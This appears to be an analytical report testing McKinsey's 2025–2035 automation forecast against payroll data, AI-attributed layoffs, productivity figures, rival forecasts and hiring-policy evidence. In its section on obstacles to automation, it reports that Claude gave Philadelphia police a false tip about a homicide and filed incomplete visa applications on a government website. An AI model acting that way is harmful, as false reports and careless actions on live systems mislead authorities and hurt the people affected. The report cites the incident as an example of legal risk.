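In McKinsey's base case, automation displaces 21 percent of today's work hours between 2025 and 2035. That averages 2.1 percentage points a year, or about 3.6 million jobs' worth of work. National statistics through late 2026 show no AI effect near that size. But adoption usually starts slowly, so the lack of a large effect in the first year is only weak evidence against the forecast.

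### The pace year by year

The table spreads the displaced hours over the decade in two ways. One is an S-curve with the shape of the faster adoption curve in McKinsey's older reports, scaled to reach the same 21 percent in 2035.

| Year | Hours displaced, even pace | Hours displaced, S-curve | Jobs removed, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.4 million |
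| 2028 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.7 million |
| 2030 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 5.9 million |
| 2035 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.3 million |

Total employment is a poor measure of these losses, because McKinsey also expects growth to add about 4.1 million jobs a year. If those jobs arrive evenly and automation follows the S-curve, employment would rise by 2.6 million in 2026. It would fall by about 5 million from 2029 through 2032 but still end the decade up 5 million. Rising employment in 2026 would therefore fit both McKinsey's forecast and a much gloomier one.

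Hiring should react sooner, because employers can reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. Productivity should eventually rise too. If the country produced the same output with 21 percent fewer hours, output per hour would grow 27 percent over the decade, or 2.4 percent a year.

### How much AI people use at work

Surveys show that many American workers use AI, but only for a small share of their working hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of workers using AI approached 50 percent. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a lower figure from a nationally representative survey: a little over a third of workers used generative AI on the job in August 2025. They used it in about 6 percent of all work hours, counting those of workers who didn't use it. By users' own estimates,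 it saved time equal to roughly 1.6 percent of all work hours.

If employers displaced 38 percent of the time saved, as in McKinsey's base case, they would need about 0.6 percent less labor. That is less than the S-curve implies for even its slow first year, though the survey leaves out robots and older software, which McKinsey also counts as automation. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

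Surveys of firms give even lower numbers. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, nearly a tenth of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in late summer 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to between a sixth and a fifth by the end of the year. Most American firms are small, and these shares count a bakery with four employees the same as a bank with 40,000. Employees may also use chatbots without the owner knowing.

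*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, similarly told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. He said that most have not used it on any scale, and that some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it.

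### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, all at Stanford, use data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 through June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compare employment by age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

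Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. If exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be 110 young workers in them for every 100 in 2022, but there are 89:

1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

The shortfall is therefore 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

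The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Separations, which include quitting and dismissal, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed. Base pay barely changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people in them use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but it was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside Claude, and workers over 40 did slightly better there. This is good evidence for McKinsey's distinction between displaced and augmented hours. It fits less well with McKinsey's expectation that office support will suffer most, because employment of young software developers has fallen too.

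The effect is still small compared with the forecast. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be at most 1.2 percent of employment in the sample after three and a half years. McKinsey's forecast implies almost twice that in a single year if the change happens at an even pace.

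### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so they check whether the gap remains after accounting for some of those differences. The table uses a longer sample, starting in 2018, and compares only the most and least exposed of the five groups.

| Difference the comparison accounts for | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed relative to least exposed |
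|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, although they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The occupations hurt most by rising borrowing costs, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Accounting for interest rates also hardly changes the estimate, but the available measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

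Technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks can't be the main reason for the gap either. Leaving out those companies makes the gap only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because managers may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't have anyone sitting beside them. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use data from online professional profiles and job postings. Remote work alone also would not explain why the payroll gap appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and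 receptionist.

Of the three differences, education most weakens the evidence that AI has hurt young workers. Accounting for college degrees cuts the estimate in half, and accounting for all three differences leaves an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, because language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI.

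Occupations with few graduates help separate these two readings. Where under 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones. The same pattern holds for workers up to age 30. Problems specific to graduates can't easily explain it. These occupations include bookkeeping and filing clerks, whose work McKinsey expects to shrink.

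Timing also raises doubt about AI's role in the decline. The most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then lost ground before ChatGPT existed. Some of the later decline could be the end of that boom. But the boom had already unwound by November 2022, and young workers in exposed jobs have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal would not explain.

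AI probably caused a good part of the gap. A reasonable range for its contribution is 8 to 18 points within the sample, but the figure for the whole country may be much smaller.

### Why national surveys show less

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The 2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error.

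The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did slightly worse than others in the payroll data but much better in the survey. ADP's payroll records lean toward larger firms, so they may miss a graduate whom a big insurer turned away but who found similar work at a hospital or a small company outside the sample. Part of the difference may also be an artifact of a change in how the Census Bureau weights the 2024 survey to account for immigration.

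Studies of total employment find even smaller effects. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in four countries, and more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, a far slower pace than McKinsey forecasts. They know their own hiring plans, even if they may not foresee what software will be able to do in 2029.

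These results don't contradict the payroll study, because a large effect on a small group can barely change an average. The payroll study also finds no widespread displacement. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) presents the same payroll data by age and exposure. The lab updates the data every month, which should make it easier to see whether the gap spreads to older workers.

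Other demand may also be hiding some displacement. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data center boom and the rise in stock prices that came with it have together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If AI were displacing some workers while investors' enthusiasm for AI created jobs for others, the unemployment rate would show only the difference. A stock market crash could then make the displacement visible suddenly.

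### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same count.

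| Period | Cuts announced | Cuts blamed on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figure for 2025 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and the May figures come from CME Group (2026). Job cuts blamed on AI have risen by 160 percent in a year, while total cuts have fallen by 41 percent. But the fall in the total is weak evidence about AI's effect, because more than half of it comes from the government, which announced nearly 300,000 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 and about 24,000 in the same months of 2026.

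At this rate, employers would blame AI for about 155,000 job cuts in 2026, a tenth of the jobs the forecast would remove in the first year of the S-curve. This comparison somewhat understates AI's effect, because announced cuts exclude positions that companies leave vacant, and the payroll study suggests that most of the effect comes from reduced hiring.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that technology companies use AI to excuse layoffs they are making because they hired too many people during and after the pandemic. One executive admitted this to him, calling the layoffs "right-sizing". Investors usually prefer a company that is adopting AI to one that made a hiring mistake. But other employers may avoid mentioning AI so as not to upset their staff, so the count could be too high or too low.

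One way to judge a company's claim that AI caused its job cuts is to check whether the company can name the work AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes this advice to Challenger and the job-postings company Lightcast. For example, a claims office that says software now reads and sorts its incoming forms is more believable than a company that mentions AI while closing an unprofitable division.

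CME Group warns that the count also doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and CFi.CN reports that it plans to do this through automation. Most of those jobs still existed when the company announced the cuts.

Until November, the employers that blamed AI for job cuts were mostly technology companies. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and automation as part of long-term plans for how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Handling routine claims is standardized and fairly easy to check, so insurance should be one of the first industries where McKinsey's forecast comes true. One month doesn't establish a trend, especially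 since employers blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October.

### Productivity

Furman estimates that US labor productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. Ten more years at that rate would let the country produce today's output with 19 percent fewer hours, close to the 21 percent that McKinsey expects automation to displace. Ordinary productivity growth already removes a good deal of labor every decade, and growth elsewhere in the economy replaces it. Some of the 36 million jobs in McKinsey's forecast may be lost in this ordinary way.

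Including the augmented hours raises the productivity growth implied by the forecast to about 4.5 percent a year, more than twice the recent rate. There is no sign yet in the data of growth that fast.

AI has contributed little to the recent productivity growth. Furman told 冯 that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is less than a third of the 1.6 percent of hours that workers in the Bick survey believed they were saving. Some of the saved time probably goes into checking AI's answers or making the workday slightly easier. In November, Furman wrote that signs of higher productivity from AI were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large".

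Other economists are more doubtful. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that companies kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus go, which raises output per worker once, without new technology. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment cannot explain, did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025 and turned negative in 2026.

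AI could still raise productivity despite weak figures so far. Ma (2026) describes the "J-curve", the idea that companies first spend heavily on a new technology and see the benefit only later. For example, a water company that assigns five people to redesign its billing pays for their hours at once, but billing gets cheaper only when the new system works. Official statistics can also miss part of the gain. According to an article in the IMF magazine *Finance & Development* (2026), companies often record the cost of training AI models as a running expense instead of an investment, and similar accounting hid the early gains from computers.

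The J-curve is a reasonable description of how computers spread, but people can use it to explain away any disappointing number. Furman's estimate of how many firms already profit from AI gives it some support. If the 10 percent that have worked out how to use AI are much more productive, and others copy them, average productivity should rise even without better software.

### How far the early data can reach

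The payroll study supports McKinsey's view that displacement begins with tasks an employer can hand over completely. It doesn't test the forecast for robots, which McKinsey expects to affect drivers, packagers and dishwashers. The data also end in June 2026, and that spring's hiring decisions reflect what employers knew about AI at the time.

Suppose a second forecast has automation displacing only a quarter as many hours by 2035 as McKinsey expects, along the same S-curve. In 2026 the two forecasts would differ by about 0.65 percent of work hours, or 1.1 million jobs' worth. In an economy with 170 million jobs, a change in interest rates or immigration could easily hide a difference that small. By the end of 2029 the gap would be 5.6 percent of hours, or about 9.5 million jobs' worth, which would be much harder to miss.

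## How does the forecast compare with others, and where could it be wrong?

McKinsey's forecast of total jobs in 2035 is in line with other forecasts. Its estimate of how much work automation will take over is higher than most economists' estimates but lower than those of some AI researchers. These forecasts measure different things, so comparing them requires some conversion.

### Employers and a bank

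The World Economic Forum asks employers what they expect. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published on December 3, 2026, the World Economic Forum surveyed companies with more than 24 million workers. They expect the world to gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032. The net gain of 89 million is 6 percent of today's jobs, which implies a base of about 1.5 billion. (That is less than half of the world's workers, so the count must leave out much informal work.)

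On that base, employers expect to lose 8.6 percent of jobs over five years, or 1.7 percent a year. McKinsey's base case removes a similar 2.1 percent a year, but the Forum's total also includes losses from trade restrictions, weak growth and changes in energy. For AI alone, 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026) gives about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) describes the net effect as close to zero.

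Eighteen million is 1.2 percent of the jobs covered. If jobs were removed at an even pace, McKinsey's base case would eliminate more than 10 percent of US jobs in the same time. Some of this gap exists because McKinsey also counts robots and older software, and because high American wages make automation more worthwhile. Some may exist because an employer may report only the net change in staff, while McKinsey counts jobs removed and jobs added separately.

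The rest depends on whether employers' current plans are a good guide to 2032. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which surveyed employers, projected the loss of 92 million jobs by 2030, about 7.7 percent of the jobs covered. AI improved enormously in the two years between that survey and the previous one, yet the expected share of jobs lost rose by less than one percentage point. Managers seem to answer with the software they already know in mind, so the survey is more useful for 2028 than for 2032.

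Employers agree with McKinsey about which jobs will shrink. According to 中财网, they expect 11 million fewer cashiers and five million fewer administrative assistants. They also expect ten million more construction workers and eight million more nurses.

Like McKinsey, the investment bank Goldman Sachs starts from tasks. Its paper *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that widespread use of generative AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. This is more comparable to the 21 percent of labor demand that automation removes in McKinsey's forecast, before growth replaces any of it, than to McKinsey's 7 percent of workers who may need a new occupation. Goldman's estimate is about a third of that 21 percent. The difference depends on how much robots and other software add to the effect of generative AI, and on how many of the automated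 hours employers turn into job cuts.

### Why some economists expect very little

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labor cost saved × labor's share of costs

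0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.54 ≈ 0.007

Acemoglu calculates that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent in ten years. By the method of McKinsey's older reports, automating 55 percent of hours would raise output per worker by up to 55 percent, about 80 times as much. Most of the gap arises because AI takes over only 4.6 percent of work in Acemoglu's calculation, a twelfth of McKinsey's figure. Acemoglu also assumes that AI saves 27 percent of the labor in the work it takes over, while McKinsey assumes that automation saves all of it. The rest of the gap arises because Acemoglu multiplies by labor's share of costs.

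Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7 percent gain over a decade is almost certainly too low for 2035. The 23 percent comes from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, in which firms often needed custom systems. A language model rented by the month costs far less to set up. The 27 percent comes from experiments with the AI of 2022 and 2023. Furman's rough estimate is that AI has added half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. That would already be about three-quarters of Acemoglu's gain, and most firms still hardly use AI.

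*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats Acemoglu's calculation with newer experiments, in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different sizes. It assumes that models will keep improving and that AI will make people 175 percent more productive at the tasks it affects, averaged over the decade, and it estimates a productivity gain of 20 percent. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent with 175 percent and leaving his other numbers unchanged gives only about 4 percent, so the higher estimate must also depend on firms using AI in several times as many tasks. It probably overstates the saving too, since a task done 2.75 times as fast costs 64 percent less, not 175 percent less.

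The forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu's. In 2025 the group projected that generative AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Think Insights' *McKinsey on Agents and Robots* notes that the group expects the effect to be small now and to grow faster through the early 2030s, when adoption in McKinsey's forecast also seems to rise most steeply.

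| Forecast | Covers | Horizon | Gain in productivity or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Recent AI | Ten years | About 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | Generative AI | 2035 | 1.5% |
| *Scaling Laws* | Language models | Ten years | 20% |
| McKinsey's base case (derived) | All automation | 2025–35 | Up to 55% |

Job losses could be large even if productivity gains are small. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes tasks away from workers but also makes the economy more productive. Demand for labor rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. If software does a billing clerk's work for 5 percent less than the clerk's wage, the clerk loses the job, but customers save almost nothing and have little extra to spend. Mediocre AI could therefore remove many of the 36 million jobs while creating few of the 41 million.

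### If AI outperforms experts before 2028

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far faster change than McKinsey. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. Such AI could do all white-collar work.

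Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as AI's historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from these figures that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extend several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. Most of these methods have AI replacing the best human AI researchers in 2027, and the slowest gives a date of mid-2028.

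The forecast has moved a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The forecast could easily be a few years early because it relies so heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company, but a delay of a few years would still put such AI well within McKinsey's forecast period.

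In that world, the first part of McKinsey's forecast to prove wrong would be its ratings of what technology can do. In 2025, McKinsey rated nonphysical work that takes up 21 percent of all hours as beyond the technology's reach. It wrote that the social and emotional part of this work remains largely out of reach "even under a full-adoption scenario". If AI could do all nonphysical work, technical automation potential would rise from 57 to 78 percent of hours, even if robots did not improve.

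The adoption curve would be the next weak point. McKinsey fitted it to technologies that people had to install, connect and learn to use. AI that outperforms experts could do much of this itself, such as writing software to link a billing system to a bank or working out a new division of labor for the office, so it could spread faster. But even if employers only follow McKinsey's fast curve, starting with today's software in 2026 and the more advanced AI in 2028, about 63 percent of all hours would be automated by 2035, assuming robots take on half of the physical work they could do.

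With McKinsey's displaced share of 38 percent, this would remove 41 million jobs, offsetting all the jobs that growth is supposed to add. That share would be unlikely to stay so low. McKinsey argues that automation will augment work in management and law because that work relies on human judgment, but when software produces better decisions than the lawyer who checks them, the check adds cost and may add mistakes. Employers would keep the lawyer only where the law requires a human signature or the client wants a person. If they displaced 70 percent of the automated hours, 75 million jobs would disappear.

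The 41 million new jobs depend on the same assumption. In its 2024 appendix, McKinsey calculates productivity by assuming that displaced workers rejoin the workforce and produce as much as before. That holds only while there are enough tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If an advertising agency wins new clients because AI has lowered its prices, and AI can also do the work for those clients, the agency grows without hiring. Care, construction and other physical work would still need people until robots improved, but software could do new desk work from the start.

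The forecast could also be wrong if automation reduces consumer spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models rapid adoption of AI that can eventually do between 40 and 80 percent of tasks. Each firm compares the falling cost of AI with wages it can't influence, and has no reason to consider that the clerks it replaces are other firms' customers. If lost wages reduce spending faster than lower prices increase it, some of the new jobs McKinsey expects would never appear.

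Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled the supply of human tasks directly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people do. In their model, machines automate simpler tasks first and reach the most complex after 20 years in one scenario and five in another. At first, workers move to harder tasks and wages can rise, because machines make everything else cheaper. Once too few tasks remain, labor is no longer scarce and wages fall, possibly before machines can do everything. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising.

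Other models suggest that the last human tasks could matter a great deal. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth stays limited because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A house needs a roof however cheap its design becomes. In the extreme case, where every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI does its part for free,

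highest possible output ÷ present output = 1 ÷ share of work only people can do

If that share were 22 percent, output could rise at most 4.5 times. There would still be full employment, and jobs would pay well, because all output would depend on the work people did. But nonphysical work now takes up 65 percent of hours, so most office workers would have to become builders, nurses or something similar. McKinsey's estimate that 11 million people would change occupation would then be far too low.

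Davidson and colleagues are less sure that such bottlenecks last. In their 2026 model, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. McKinsey and these forecasters therefore disagree about how long a large amount of necessary work will still need people. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a policy group, traces the wider dispute between economists and technologists to the same question. Economists reason from past technologies, while technologists expect human mental work to become redundant. ARI concludes that even a moderate probability of such redundancy is reason to prepare. McKinsey conceded in 2025 that AI might not follow the historical pattern, but its range of 6 to 16 million barely allows for that possibility.

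### What could keep employers from automating

Better AI does not always lead to more finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Suppose a programmer used to spend six hours writing a feature and four hours reviewing it. If AI writes the code instantly but makes it twice as long, the review takes eight hours, and the total time falls by only a fifth.

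Unreliable systems also create legal risk. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic found that Claude had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and had submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. An employer that faces similar mistakes may also restrict what its software can do, which would reduce the labor it saves.

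Liability can make cheap software more expensive than a person. The full cost of a decision is the price of making it plus the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage the mistake would cause, as in this invented example from the water company.

| | Clerk | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Price per decision | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Full cost if a mistake costs $20 | $4.01 | $0.12 |
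| Full cost if a mistake costs $10,000 | $9.00 | $10.10 |

The software is much cheaper than the clerk for ordinary bills, but more expensive for decisions to cut off a customer's water, where a mistake could harm someone who needs dialysis at home. If it became as accurate as the clerk, it would be cheaper for those decisions too, at $5.10 against $9.00, unless courts awarded higher damages for a machine's mistakes. Liability therefore delays automation most where software is still less reliable than people, though its reliability is improving.

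Regulation and reorganization may remain barriers for longer. A hospital can't let software prescribe on its own until the law permits it, however accurate the software is. McKinsey combines all such barriers in the two parameters of its adoption curve, so the curve can't show what happens if one barrier, such as licensing, stays in place while the others fall.

If these obstacles kept automation to 30 percent of hours by 2035, and employers displaced 38 percent of those hours, about 19 million jobs would disappear instead of 36 million. Growth would probably also add fewer than 41 million jobs, because there would be fewer data centers and less income from automation.

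However, automation can spread faster than old companies adopt it. Think Insights expects most companies to wait and make small changes, but expects companies built around AI to move aggressively. A new insurer with 50 employees, for example, has no old claims department to reorganize. If it charges less than an established insurer with 5,000 employees, it can take customers from the older company, which may then need fewer staff even if it automates nothing.

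The argument that McKinsey's forecast is too fast depends on obstacles outside the technology lasting until 2035. They probably will for much physical work. For office work, the forecast is more likely to be too slow, because a better model can reach millions of computers in a day.

### McKinsey's interest in the message

McKinsey sells advice on AI and on reorganizing workforces. A forecast of large but manageable change suits the firm, because a forecast of little change would give companies no reason to buy that advice, and one of mass unemployment might lead governments to restrict the technology. In its 2024 report, McKinsey followed its forecast by urging companies to set up "win rooms" for recruiting AI specialists and to send their leaders on an "executive-education journey". The head of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI consulting business, gave guidance on the report.

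In defense of the institute's independence, McKinsey states that the firm's partners pay for all of its work and that no business, government or other institution commissions or funds it. But the partners earn their money from consulting, so this arrangement doesn't remove the firm's own interest.

A better defense of the forecast is that McKinsey publishes its methods, with enough of its data sources and formulas in the appendices for an outsider to find weak points. Two outside economists, Simon Johnson and Christopher Pissarides, advised on the 2024 report. Johnson wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a skeptical history of technology, with Acemoglu, so he is hardly a promoter of AI. McKinsey also gives a wide range around its estimate of 11 million.

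McKinsey's past mistakes don't look like salesmanship either. It expected software to take years longer to master language than it did, and a firm that only wanted to sell AI would have predicted it too early.

Agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence. McKinsey found in 2024 that its survey of executives gave results similar to the World Economic Forum's, but both surveys asked employers, who may overlook the same things. The Forum also depends on large companies for its membership. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has no consulting business, projects a similar job total, but that total largely follows from its assumption of full employment.

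McKinsey's commercial interest matters most for the displaced share, where the evidence is thinnest. A firm with the opposite interest, such as one selling unemployment insurance, could have defended 50 percent as easily as McKinsey's 38 percent, and the higher figure would mean a net loss of jobs. Nothing suggests that McKinsey chose its figure to please clients.

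## What does McKinsey propose, and is there evidence that it works?

McKinsey hopes to make more pathways direct, mainly by lowering credential barriers and making retraining cheaper. Most of its proposals appear in Catlin's Fortune article.

| Who would act | What McKinsey suggests |
|---|---|
| Employers | Hire on demonstrated skills, drop degree requirements that no law demands, use practical assessments, build apprenticeships for current workers, fill more jobs from within, track how workers fare |
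| States | Prune occupational licensing, make credentials "stackable" so that short ones add up to longer ones |
| Colleges and training agencies | Design courses backward from what growing jobs require, publish what graduates earn |
| Governments | Subsidize education, give individuals and companies tax breaks for retraining |

Employers, states and colleges have tried versions of nearly all of these proposals. One kind of training has had the best results, while dropping degree requirements, which looks like the easiest change, has been disappointing.

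### Hiring on skills

*Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, compared the people companies hired for the same roles before and after they stopped requiring degrees. The number of roles that lost a degree requirement each year rose almost fourfold between 2014 and 2023. But in a sample of 11,300 of these roles, the share of new hires without a degree grew by only about 3.5 percentage points (Kinni, 2024, in *This Week in Leadership, March 25, 2024*).

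So for every 100 people hired into these jobs, three or four more than before had no degree. Most job ads never changed, and Sigelman and colleagues estimate the overall effect at fewer than one in 700 hires, or about 97,000 people a year.

Companies varied widely around this average. Academica's *Skill-based hiring lags behind policy changes* reports that 45 percent of the companies changed their policy in name only. Another 18 percent hired more people without degrees for a while but did not keep it up. The remaining 37 percent account for almost all of the change. A manager who has always picked graduates can keep choosing them after the personnel department removes the degree requirement from the job ad.

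McKinsey's forecast shortage of workers could make employers less choosy. The study gives only modest support for that. It covers 2021 and 2022, when employers were desperate for staff, yet most hardly changed whom they hired.

Companies that do change how they hire seem to benefit. In *The Skillability Index*, Woodyard, Saleh and colleagues (2026) cite 20 percent higher retention and 25 percent salary increases for workers, but add that most organizations still struggle to put their policies into practice. Employers probably started with the most promising applicants, though, so later hires without degrees may not do as well.

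Managers can use practical assessments in place of the degree. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. People hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer, and managers who often overruled its recommendations hired workers who left sooner. But the OECD's *Practical considerations for a skills-first approach* lists bias and weaker worker protections among the risks of skills-first hiring. A timed typing test, for example, could screen out an older clerk who makes fewer mistakes.

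Bidwell's *Paying More to Get Less* (2011) also gives some support to Catlin's claim that training a current worker costs less than hiring a credentialed outsider. It used personnel records from an investment bank and found that the bank paid outsiders about 18 percent more than people it promoted into similar jobs. The outsiders also got worse performance reviews for their first two years. A company knows much more about its own staff than about applicants, and this explanation probably applies to billing clerks too, although their work is very different from bankers' work.

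Apprenticeships have a good record too, though nobody has tested them as rigorously. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica in ten states found that, nine years after enrolling, apprentices earned almost $6,000 a year more than similar people. More determined people may have been more likely to stay in an apprenticeship, so the true effect could be smaller.

Moving staff internally works only if the company has openings. Catlin's example is a company that lays off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another. A water company with two surplus clerks and no vacancies can't move them. Estrada reports that McKinsey also wants companies to track how many employees move into new roles and how they fare, along with the savings from AI. A company that tracks only savings would record the same success whether its two clerks became meter technicians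 or went on unemployment benefits.

### Licenses and short credentials

The law requires a credential for 38 percent of growing jobs, and employers can't change that by themselves. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raises pay but reduces employment, and that on balance workers and consumers lose about 12 percent of the benefit they would otherwise get from the occupation.

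Removing some licensing requirements should therefore let more people into licensed jobs, but it would also tend to lower the pay in those jobs. A displaced clerk would usually still benefit, since a job with slightly lower pay is better than one the clerk can't enter. Workers who already hold the license have good reason to oppose the change, and they are better organized than the clerks.

The larger limit is that many of these licenses are in health care, where they protect patients, and ending licenses for jobs such as hair braiding would not help anyone become a nurse.

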